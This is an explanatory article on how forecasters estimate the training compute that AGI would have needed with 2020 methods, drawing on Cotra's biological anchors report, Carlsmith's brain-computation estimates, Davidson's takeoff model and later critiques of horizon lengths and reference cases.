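# How much compute would have sufficed to train AGI with 2020 methods

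## What exactly is being estimated

The 2020 training requirement is the amount of computation that would have sufficed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. Forecasters use it to predict when AI might match human professionals. Nobody has built AGI with 2020 methods or had the computers to try, so forecasters have to infer the requirement from the human brain, evolution and smaller AI systems. Published medians run from about 3e29 to 1e36 arithmetic operations (1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros), while the largest training runs of 2020 used about 3e23. The best-known estimate comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, a concept closely related to AGI.

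### Basic vocabulary

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication by a computer. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, performs 1e21 FLOP.

Forecasters work in powers of ten because the quantities are large. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude (OOM), so 12 OOMs are a factor of a trillion. Multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, which is how 1e15 times 1e6 came to 1e21 above. Numbers that look close in this notation can be far apart. For example, 1e36 is about three million times as large as 3e29.

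A neural network, the kind of program behind most recent AI, turns an input such as a photograph or a passage of text into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers used in those calculations. According to Cotra, a simple network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter each time it processes an input. A network with twice as many parameters therefore takes about twice as much computation to run.

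Training sets the parameters. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of Cotra's method for lay readers, describes it as a massive amount of trial and error. The network starts in a random state and receives, say, a million photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". After each one, the training software adjusts the parameters so that the answer on similar photographs is more likely to be right. Running the finished network on a new photograph takes one pass through the arithmetic, while training takes at least one pass for every example, plus the adjustments. Training compute (the total FLOP used in training) therefore exceeds the compute for a single use by many OOMs.

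To compare a network with a person, Cotra measures the computation the network uses per subjective second, which is the amount of running that corresponds to one second of human thought or action. Her example, repeated in a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, is reading. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however short that is.

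A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error, or the amount of data it needs, to its size and training compute. Researchers fit the formula to a series of trained models, and forecasters then extend it to models that nobody has trained. If data needs grow in proportion to parameters, a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute per example and needs ten times as many examples, so its training compute rises a hundredfold.

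### The counterfactual

A footnote in Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), another Open Philanthropy report, states the hypothetical most fully. Experts in 2020 receive a new quantity of compute and have about 2 to 5 years to experiment with it and design a training run. The quantity suffices if they could train AGI that way. Cotra is less exact about the time. She conditions on 2020 architectures and algorithms, including optimisation techniques that "researchers could design in a few years of effort".

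The experts get the compute for free, which matters because Karnofsky put the cost of one such training run at roughly a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than all the wealth in the world. He had in mind a model ten times the size of the human brain, training on tasks where each try takes days, weeks or months of thought. The FLOP figure covers only the run that produces the system, not the experiments that lead up to it.

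The hypothetical holds the stock of ideas fixed but lets the engineering change. The experts have the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters a little after each batch of examples. They may work out how to keep an enormous run stable, tune its settings, collect data and build simulated environments for the model to practise in. Cotra takes the data and environments as given, and Davidson does not model them as a separate input. So neither predicts that a real laboratory given this much compute in 2020 would have succeeded. Karnofsky concedes that it may be prohibitively difficult to set up the training so that a model gets enough tries at the tasks that matter.

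The length of the experimental period affects the answer. With no time at all, the experts would have to use a recipe tuned on models trained with many OOMs less compute and hope that it still worked. With twenty years, they would come up with new ideas, and the estimate would move towards the requirement for 2040 methods. The time limit also affects Cotra's probabilities. She gives 10% to the hypothesis that a transformative model needs only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and doubts that researchers could quickly discover such an architecture. People disagree about where a few years of tinkering ends and a new idea begins.

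### An amount that suffices and the least that would

Davidson writes of an amount that "would have been sufficient", Cotra of the minimum. If extra compute never does harm, the two fit together. Write C_min for the least compute that would have worked. Any amount C then suffices exactly when it is at least as large as C_min, and

P(C would suffice) = P(C_min ≤ C).

A probability distribution over the minimum therefore also gives, for every amount, the chance that it would have been enough.

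The compute needed for one workable way of training AGI is an upper bound on the requirement, though it is sometimes confused with the requirement itself. Another way may need less. Cotra allows for this by giving about 80% to the proposition that either a brain-scale network would work if each of its training examples took subjective months or years, or something needing less compute would. The medians of her network estimates range from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP. A forecaster who wants an amount that would very probably have sufficed will quote about 1e38 FLOP, while one who wants even odds will quote much less. Davidson's median, for example, is 1e36 FLOP, even though his target is harder than Cotra's.

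### AGI and transformative AI

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He counts any part of a job as cognitive if a person could in principle do it remotely or if the human brain does it. This includes nearly all office work and some of a plumber's work. The AGI may be one system or many narrow ones working together. The standard is demanding because the hardest task determines how much compute is needed.

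Cotra estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, which she defined in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. She imagines a single trained model that users copy and deploy everywhere. She thinks a virtual human, able to do remote work about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a person, would be more than enough to cause this growth. A transformative model could be better than people at some things and have gaps elsewhere, and she would place it somewhat below human ability overall.

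AGI should therefore need at least as much training compute as transformative AI. Davidson assumes it needs 1 OOM more. That difference is small compared with the spread of the estimate itself, which Cotra told Filan covers about 22 OOMs. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same biological comparisons if she had defined her target somewhat differently. That seems right, since none of the comparisons is precise enough to separate a very good remote worker from a slightly worse one.

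Lowering the bar further reduces the estimate more. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, training with 2020 algorithms would take 1e36 FLOP for AI that can perform every cognitive task, and 1e32 FLOP for AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. He thinks the gap between the two could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8 OOMs. Someone who defines "AGI" as AI that does a large share of the economy's cognitive work could therefore give an estimate thousands of times lower than Davidson's while disagreeing with him only about the definition.

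Whether a model "can perform" a task also depends on how much compute it may use when running. A finished model often does better if it has longer to think, for instance by generating many answers and submitting the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which making 100 attempts at each mathematics problem and selecting one helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. His definition of AGI excludes using more running compute to make up for less training compute. He thinks that allowing this could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs, possibly more.

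### How the quantity entered forecasting

Biological forecasts of AI predate Cotra's. She told Filan that writers in the 1990s, including, as she recalled, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil, expected AGI once a computer as powerful as the human brain became cheap, and tended to predict it would arrive between 2010 and 2030. She objected that even with a computer able to run the brain's program, someone still has to find that program. Machine learning does this by training, which takes far more compute than running one brain-sized model.

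Her draft of July 2020 made that cost one of four inputs to a forecast. The other three are algorithmic progress (improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given performance), the price of compute, and the amount that someone would spend on one training run. Let R be the 2020 training requirement. For a later year, let A be the factor by which better algorithms have cut it, F the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and S the spending in dollars. A transformative model is affordable in that year if

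R / A ≤ F × S.

According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that she entered these as single trajectories, while R was a full probability distribution. The wide spread of dates in her forecast therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about R.

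The separation also helps in judging the forecast afterwards. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) considers that date no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which she assumed to be about 30% a year and later data put at about 200%. That error is in A, so it changes the date but not R.

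Davidson adopted Cotra's distribution in June 2023 to study a different question, how quickly AI would go from performing a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Apart from the shift of 1 OOM for AGI, he reduced the probability of needing more compute than evolution used from 10% to 4%. He called the requirement "highly uncertain and very large compared to today's biggest training runs", and it affected his results on speed more than any other input. When he replaced his distribution with one whose median was about 1e31, the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks moved from 2043 to 2033. Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* has the same four components as Cotra's forecast but derives the requirement from scaling laws.

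### Effective compute

Davidson's report also popularised a convenient way of keeping the books. Instead of lowering the requirement each year as algorithms improve, he holds it at its 2020 level and gives later training runs credit for their better algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

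"Software" is an index set to 1 in 2020. Davidson gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A company that spends $100 million on a training run in 2025, at a price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, buys 1e25 physical FLOP. If software is at 10, the run amounts to 1e26 effective FLOP, meaning that developers limited to 2020 algorithms would have needed 1e26 physical FLOP to match it. The spending and price are illustrative round numbers, although the price is close to that of a run Cotra describes, which used about 1e23 FLOP and cost around $1 million.

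By the same arithmetic, if AGI needed 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and software later became 1,000 times as efficient, a training run of 1e33 physical FLOP would be enough. The method assumes that every improvement in ideas is equivalent to some multiple of compute. Davidson openly accepts this. In his framework, AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches to machine learning, without new paradigms.

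### The steps of the estimate

The estimate itself, R, is built up in the following order.

1. Estimate how many FLOP the finished system would perform per subjective second, starting from the human brain.
2. Convert that running cost into a training cost, using the number of parameters, a scaling law for data, and the amount of experience that each useful training signal takes.
3. Make separate estimates from other biological quantities: the computation in one human lifetime, the size of the genome, and the computation in all of evolution.
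4. Make further estimates that do without the brain, from the performance of trained models and from imagined projects with vast amounts of compute.
5. Give each method a probability and combine the results into one distribution.
6. Compare that distribution with real training runs, and ask whether "2020 methods" is a clear enough condition for the number to mean anything.

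## Step one: how much computation the finished system would run on

Forecasters first estimate how many FLOP the finished system would perform per subjective second. No machine in 2020 had the target abilities, so there was none to measure, and most forecasters start from the human brain, which does have them. Epoch AI explains that Cotra treats the brain as a "proof of concept" for general intelligence. Whatever amount of computation a brain does is enough for human-level thought, so she uses that amount as a starting point.

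Her figure for the brain draws on Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), another Open Philanthropy report. Carlsmith trained as a philosopher and consulted more than 30 experts, mostly neuroscientists. He describes his calculations as back-of-the-envelope.

### What a FLOP/s figure for the brain means

"The brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s" is shorthand for saying that a computer would have to run at that speed to perform the brain's cognitive tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. Carlsmith is estimating this required speed. Neurons do not add and multiply floating-point numbers, and he does not assume that anything in the brain resembles a FLOP. He defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs, so it does not matter how the computer gets from one to the other. His examples include reading a description of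 a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour, and reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's.

The figure covers only arithmetic. Carlsmith assumes the computer has enough memory, and moves data quickly enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Real computers often fail to do this, so a machine with the right FLOP/s rating might still be too slow.

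Like a training requirement, the figure can exceed the minimum needed, since a program that works quite differently from the brain might need fewer FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is necessary.

Computers of this speed already existed in 2020. Carlsmith lists the V100, a graphics chip used for AI, at about 1e14 FLOP/s and $10,000, so ten of them would reach 1e15 FLOP/s for about $100,000. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, reached 4e17 FLOP/s. But nobody had the trained model to run on these computers, and training a model takes far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, a program that classifies photographs, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

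### Counting synaptic events

Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has about 100 billion neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre that meets other cells at junctions called synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can release chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the receiving cell. If that voltage passes a threshold, the receiving cell fires a spike too. Neuroscientists often summarise the effect of a spike at a given synapse with one number, the synaptic weight, which works much like a parameter in an artificial network.

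Cotra takes from Carlsmith's report that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses and that a spike reaches each of them about 0.1 to 2 times a second. The number of synaptic events per second is therefore between

1e14 × 0.1 = 1e13 and 1e15 × 2 = 2e15.

The estimate also depends on how many FLOP each event takes. The simplest model multiplies the spike by the synaptic weight and adds the result to a running total for the receiving cell, which takes 2 FLOP. At that rate, the whole brain comes to between 2e13 and 4e15 FLOP/s. The geometric mean of the range of events is about 1.4e14 per second, which at 7 FLOP per event gives 1e15 FLOP/s.

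Carlsmith finds estimates from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s plausible. With the highest estimate of events per second, reaching 1e17 FLOP/s would take about 50 FLOP per event. Some of the extra arithmetic might be for learning, since synaptic weights change with the recent activity of the cells on both sides, and a model that learns has to calculate those changes. Some might be for modeling the receiving cell, which may do more than add up its inputs.

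The level of detail a modeller chooses can affect the compute estimate more than the number of synapses does. Updating the internal state of 1e11 neurons a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, takes 1e15 FLOP/s. Also updating every synapse a thousand times a second, including those that no spike has reached, adds at least 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. The synaptic estimate is much lower because it includes no computation for silent synapses.

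The brain also has signals that the count leaves out. Some neurons exchange current directly through electrical junctions. Others release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect many cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, keep neurons alive and may also help process information. Some of this may take little compute to model, since a chemical that drifts slowly past thousands of cells does not need thousands of separate updates. Carlsmith thinks the considerations that would push his range down are stronger than those that would push it up.

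### Estimates from brain regions, energy and communication

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to find a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scale up the computer's FLOP/s to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method and applies it to the retina and the visual cortex. For example, ResNet-152 takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify an image. Suppose, for illustration, that a person recognises ten images a second using 1% of the brain. Matching that 1% would take 1e11 FLOP/s, so matching the whole brain would take 1e13. If the same work used only 0.1% of the brain, the estimate would be 1e14.

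The visual cortex does more than name objects, and nobody knows exactly what else it does, so a program that matches it at naming objects may be doing only a small part of its work. The retina's job is better understood, but the retina may not be typical of the brain. Carlsmith therefore gives these estimates less weight. He treats the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that 1e13 to 1e17 is not far too low. Some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal cells are higher, and he gives them still less weight.

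Energy gives an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it cannot erase more than about

20 / 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second.

If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit that the brain erases, 7e21 FLOP/s is enough. Landauer's principle does not guarantee that assumption. Carlsmith says the method is not airtight, but he thinks it unlikely that the requirement exceeds limits of this kind, and several of the experts he consulted were quite confident that it does not. The calculation assumes that the brain uses energy with perfect efficiency, so the true figure could be far lower.

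Carlsmith also mentions a communication method. Computers have to move data as well as do arithmetic, so the amount of communication between neurons might indicate how much arithmetic would accompany it. He had not vetted the estimates from this method and included them mainly to encourage further work.

### How firm is 1e15?

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, so his median for the minimum required is at most 1e15 and may well be lower. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is required. For the type of brain model he takes most seriously, his median is about 1e15.

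The evidence from neuroscience is thin. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites Jonas and Kording (2017), who applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. The methods found interesting structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could record and manipulate everything in it. Failing to find a complicated process in the brain is therefore poor evidence that the process is absent.

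Experts who agree on all this still give very different numbers, and Carlsmith attributes much of the disagreement to where they put the burden of proof. Some start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence before adding anything, while others start from the full biophysical complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. There is little evidence either way, so people tend to end up near where they started. Carlsmith adds that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures, since he did not seek a representative sample.

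### From the brain to a model of 2020

Cotra centers her estimate for a transformative model on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, 1 OOM above her central estimate for the brain. The extra OOM accounts for how well 2020 architectures use their FLOP compared with the brain. The brain estimate can't account for this because it doesn't depend on the state of algorithms. A forecaster in 1980 with the same neuroscience would also have arrived at 1e15, although the algorithms of 1980 were much worse. Using 1e15 for both years would imply that forty years of research had not reduced the computation needed to run a transformative model.

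Part of her evidence is a set of comparisons between machines and the living things that do the same job.

| Machine | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 2 to 3 OOMs worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 1 to 2 OOMs worse |
| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | Up to 1 OOM better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 4 OOMs worse |
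| V100 chip | FLOP per watt | 1 to 2 OOMs worse |
| Camera sensor | Performance for a given power | 3 to 4 OOMs worse |

The numbers behind the table are rough. A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 150 watts on average. A pair of kidneys uses perhaps half a watt, about 300 times less. Solar panels capture sunlight slightly better than leaves, but take about 4,000 days to generate the energy used to make them, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day.

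A V100 delivers about 5e13 FLOP/s for 300 watts (Carlsmith's 1e14 is a rounder figure). A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts does about 300 times as much computation per watt. The table shows a smaller gap because it adjusts for the chip's higher numerical precision and for the extra data the chip moves per FLOP.

Machines typically need 2 to 3 OOMs more energy or mass than their biological counterparts for the same performance, but the gap depends heavily on the measure, as the two rows for solar panels show. The chip is also an odd case to include, because its FLOP per watt determine a model's electricity bill, while Cotra needs the number of FLOP the model performs. The chip's comparison with the brain also already assumes that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s.

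She did not add the full 2 to 3 OOMs. A transformative model needs to be good only at the tasks that matter in a modern economy, while evolution also had to equip people to survive in the wild. She guessed that this difference lowers the requirement by about 1 OOM. Natural selection had an immense amount of time to improve the brain, but human designers can plan ahead and copy what evolution found, and she judged that these two factors roughly cancel out.

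Finally, Cotra compared AI models with animals whose brains use a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game *StarCraft II*, uses about as much as a bee's brain, and she found it reasonable to call the program about as sophisticated as a bee. The language model GPT-3 uses somewhat more, and she thought it more sophisticated than a bee. She describes the 1 OOM shift as a modest factor based on "qualitative considerations" about how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seem, with no formula for combining the evidence.

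### Schneider-Joseph's objection

In a 2026 comment on *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, David Schneider-Joseph objected to these reference cases. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, repeated the objection in *Open Thread 422*. Schneider-Joseph quotes Cotra as estimating the gap at "~2.5 OOM worse [than the brain], +/- 1 OOM" based on dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100. He says most of these cases have little to do with machine-learning algorithms in 2020 and would have given a very similar answer twenty years earlier or later.

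The quoted 2.5 OOMs exceed the 1 OOM by which Cotra raised her estimate of the computation needed to run the system. They match the middle of the 2 to 3 OOMs that comparisons with biology typically give, but those comparisons were only one of the things she considered. The objection therefore applies to part of her case for 1e16. It also affects her estimate based on the computation of a human lifetime, which uses similar comparisons.

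She estimates that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for training every two to three years. Over twenty years, that comes to seven to ten halvings, or a reduction of 2 to 3 OOMs. Some of the reduction could come from needing less data, which wouldn't change how much compute the model takes to run. But if even half of it came from models that take less compute to run, the right adjustment for 2000 would be 1 to 1.5 OOMs larger than the one for 2020, a difference we can't measure by comparing a dialysis machine with a kidney.

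Schneider-Joseph's claim about dates does not hold for the V100. In 2000 a Celeron, an ordinary desktop processor, delivered about 5e8 FLOP/s for 20 watts, about 2 million times less per watt than a brain at 1e15 FLOP/s. That is a gap of more than 6 OOMs, against about 2.5 for the V100 before any allowances. This doesn't rescue the argument, because the gap narrowed through better chips, and a forecaster who used it to measure progress in algorithms would be measuring progress in hardware.

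Alexander found the point interesting enough to ask whether everyone who had worked on the forecast had missed it. Cotra's best answer is probably the comparison with animals, which does depend on the date. A program from 2000 that used as much computation as a bee's brain would have looked much less impressive beside a bee than AlphaStar did. The weakness of this comparison is that someone has to judge whether playing *StarCraft II* is as hard as what a bee does.

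*How does bee learning compare with machine learning* tried to make the comparison more exact by testing bees and AI models on the same kind of task, learning to classify images from a few examples. The post broadly supports Cotra's approach but suggests that a transformative model might need less computation than the brain. One reader thought the comparison favoured the AI models and that its factor of 1,000 should not be used directly in a forecast. His own "wild" guess was that a transformative model would use 20 times less compute than a human. If the brain uses 1e15 FLOP per second, that is 5e13 FLOP per subjective second, 200 times below Cotra's central figure. Another reader objected that the post compared only the compute used to run the models, when most of the compute goes into training them.

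The machines in the table suggest a figure above the brain's, and the bees suggest one below it. The bee comparison is the evidence most relevant to 2020 algorithms, and it points in the opposite direction from Cotra's adjustment, though it rests on one kind of task and a guess. Schneider-Joseph's objection weakens the support for 1e16 somewhat but doesn't show whether the figure should be higher or lower. It also complicates the retrospective's account, which attributes the forecast's error mainly to the rate of algorithmic progress after 2020. If Cotra misjudged how good algorithms already were in 2020, the estimate of the 2020 requirement was wrong too.

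### How much uncertainty goes into the next step

Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s spans 4 OOMs and doesn't account for how a 2020 model compares with a brain. To allow for this, Cotra added 1 OOM to the median of her distribution and about 2 OOMs to its standard deviation. Even if the standard deviation were only 2 OOMs in total, a bell curve centred on 1e16 would give about a one-in-three chance that the true value is outside 1e14 to 1e18.

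These 4 orders of magnitude become 8 in the compute needed for training if the number of parameters rises in proportion to the compute needed to run the system, and the training data needed rises in proportion to the number of parameters.

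## Step two: from running cost to training cost

On Cotra's central estimate, running a transformative model for one subjective second would take about 1e16 FLOP. She calculates the cost of training it with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the running cost, in FLOP per subjective second.
- H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience (in subjective seconds) that the model needs on average to get one useful training signal.
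- P is the number of parameters.
- K·P^α is the number of useful signals the model needs. K and α are constants from a scaling law.

H times K·P^α is the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute in FLOP. A model with F = 1e16 that needs 1e14 signals, at 10 subjective seconds each, would take 1e16 × 10 × 1e14 = 1e31 FLOP to train. The formula leaves out the compute for running the games or simulated worlds in which the model practises, because Cotra expects them to take much less compute than the model does.

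### From FLOP to parameters

Cotra derives P from F, since a network that does more arithmetic usually has more parameters. She estimates that common designs use 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time an input passes through the network.

She thinks a transformative model would make 0.1 to 10 passes a second, partly because spikes reach each synapse in the brain at a similar rate. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, so a model that handles one token (a word or part of one) per pass would need a few passes a second. Human reaction times are about 250 milliseconds, and closer to 100 for fighter pilots, which suggests 4 to 10 passes a second. Multiplying her range of 0.1 to 10 passes a second by 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second.

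A model that runs on 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would therefore have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Cotra favours the lower half of this range. A model with fewer parameters needs less data, so researchers have a reason to get more arithmetic out of each one. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives

P = 1e16 / 30 ≈ 3e14,

slightly fewer than her figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

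Unusual designs can fall well outside the range. The chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters, while GShard, a language model from 2020, uses only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. Even within the range, P varies by 4 OOMs. With α at 0.8, Cotra's central value, the data requirement and the training compute both vary by 3.2 OOMs as a result.

### From parameters to data

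An exponent of 1 would mean that a model with twice as many parameters needs twice as much data. With an exponent of 0.8, it needs about 1.7 times as much. Cotra started from theoretical results that favour 1 and then looked at experiments, where the exponents ran from 0.37 to 1.39. With K = 1,700, a model of 3e14 parameters needs

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 signals,

or about two per parameter.

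She illustrates the whole formula with something nobody had managed by 2020, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People take a few hours to get good at a new game, so she sets H to one hour, or 3,600 subjective seconds. She guesses that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, with F = 1e11 and P = 3e9. The steps are:

1. (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 3.8e7.
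2. 1,700 × 3.8e7 ≈ 6.5e10 signals.
3. 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25 FLOP.

Her printed calculation uses 1e11 as the parameter count, but the result she gives fits 3e9. At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost $200 million, and she wasn't surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with little commercial value.

Most of this cost comes from the horizon. If the same model got a useful signal every second instead of every hour, training would take 6.5e21 FLOP and cost about $65,000.

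### What effective horizon length measures

Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty. For a transformative model, she finds everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

The effective horizon length is how much experience a model needs, on average, before the training software can determine with reasonable confidence whether a small change to the model's parameters helped. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback after every word. In an example from Epoch AI, a model that judges whether a sentence is true gets feedback only after reading the sentence, so its horizon is about one sentence long. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback comes in less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years. The two horizons could differ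 by as much as 8 OOMs.

Noise also lengthens the effective horizon. If a ten-minute game depends so much on luck that it takes a hundred games to tell a better player from a worse one, the effective horizon is about 1,000 minutes. Effective horizon length is a property of training, unlike the task lengths published by the research organisation METR, which describe what finished models can do.

### The case for long horizons

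Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how much practice AI systems need. Professional *StarCraft* or *Dota 2* players usually train for a few years, while AlphaStar played *StarCraft* for 400,000 subjective years and OpenAI's *Dota 2* program played for 7,000. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about 3,000 years of reading at human speed, and Cotra still considered it much less useful than a person for almost any job that involves language.

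A transformative model would have to do better than this. To make the economy grow ten times faster, it would have to take over a wide range of jobs, learning each one as a new employee does, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering in fields that its training data didn't cover. Cotra doubts that researchers could write a learning procedure this efficient by hand. They had used stochastic gradient descent for decades without dramatically reducing the amount of data it needed.

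She expects them to use meta-learning instead, where the slow hand-written procedure searches for a model that has its own, much faster way of learning. She thinks evolution did something similar. Natural selection shaped the brain's structure, its motivation and attention, and its development through childhood, over hundreds of millions of generations. A generation lasted several months or years for most of that time. By analogy, it might take months or years of experience to find out which of two similar models learns better.

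She writes that such training might involve many copies of a model competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. Or a model could spend a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, then get one verdict from a human judge. Either way, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, since training in real time would take far too long.

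The analogy with generations is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection could favor an animal for learning well only through its survival and offspring. A researcher can test a model on a new skill and grade it the same afternoon, so generation length reflects the constraints on evolution more than the time such a test requires.

### The case for short horizons

Cotra thinks models trained on short horizons could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work people do, or make it much more efficient. Her example is customer service calls. Developers would train a language model on internet text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors. She expects the horizon to be much shorter than the few minutes a call lasts, because much of the training goes into producing sensible English, where nearly every word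 gives feedback, and because a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said.

Harder tasks might also have a shorter horizon than they seem. A model can learn by imitating experts, who already know which actions pay off in the long run. People can also reward the model immediately for good actions. Similarly, small children do homework and brush their teeth for immediate approval from adults, who approve because these habits pay off years later.

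Long reasoning can also be split into short steps. A person who decides to sell a company can usually explain the decision as a chain of simpler judgments. A model could learn to make the simple judgments, combine many of them into a slow, careful decision, and then learn to reach the same decision directly. DeepMind trained its game-playing program AlphaGo Zero in a similar way.

Some skills may also carry over from short problems to long ones. A large enough model trained to add numbers with one, two, three or more digits would probably learn the rules of arithmetic eventually and then add numbers of any length.

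Finally, long-term behaviour may be simple enough to need few examples. Cotra imagines a simulated body that is very hard to control and gets a reward if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move takes many short lessons, while learning to go left takes only a few long ones. If the model needs N lessons of one step and M lessons of 10,000 steps, the average horizon is

(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M).

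With a million short lessons and a hundred long ones, the average lesson is only about two steps long. She sees something like this in OpenAI's *Dota 2* program. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

Many of these techniques take time to develop, and Cotra thinks they are more likely to reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Under the 2020 requirement, experts have only a few years to make them work. A persuasive argument that AI developers will manage with short horizons may therefore be weaker evidence about what researchers could have done with 2020 methods.

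### Averaging over many horizons

Real training mixes short and long horizons. Cotra describes three views of how they average out, and says differing intuitions about this seem to be an important cause of disagreement over when transformative AI will arrive.

On one view, a model learns nearly all the concepts it needs by predicting text and other data, which gives it constant feedback. It then needs very little extra training for each job, so the effective horizon stays short.

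Another view is that some fixed share of the data has to be long-horizon. If 1% of the signals take a subjective year each, the average is at least 1% of a year, or about three and a half days, however short the rest are. Cotra leaned towards this view when she began, but ended up very uncertain.

The remaining view is that the need for data falls off as horizons lengthen, because short skills partly carry over to longer ones. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next, and so on. Her figures follow if there are ten horizons, each ten times as long as the one before, from 1 subjective second to 1e9 (about 32 years), and the longest gets all the data that is left:

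H = q × [1 + 10(1−q) + 100(1−q)² + … + 1e8(1−q)⁸] + 1e9(1−q)⁹.

H is about 920 seconds (15 minutes) if q = 0.8 and about 1.4e8 seconds (4.4 years) if q = 0.2. Changing q from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore raises the training requirement by a factor of 150,000, and nobody knows how to measure q.

The sum is so sensitive to q because each step multiplies the horizon by ten and the remaining data by 1−q. The long horizons take up most of the training unless 1−q is less than a tenth, as it is at q = 0.95, where H is only about two seconds. A forecaster who expects training to take little compute therefore has to believe that each tenfold increase in horizon removes over 90% of the need for data, which is a strong assumption about how well skills carry over.

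### Three estimates

Cotra divides the possible horizons into three ranges of 3 OOMs each. Within a range she treats every OOM as equally likely, so the median is the geometric mean of its endpoints. The short range begins near the shortest horizons of problems researchers were already solving. The long range ends beyond the time it took a prehistoric human to grow up and have children.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
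|---|---|---|---|
| Range of H, subjective seconds | 1 to 1e3 | 1e3 to 1e6 | 1e6 to 1e9 |
| Median H | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours | 1 year |
| Cotra's median, FLOP | 1e31 | 3e34 | 1e38 |
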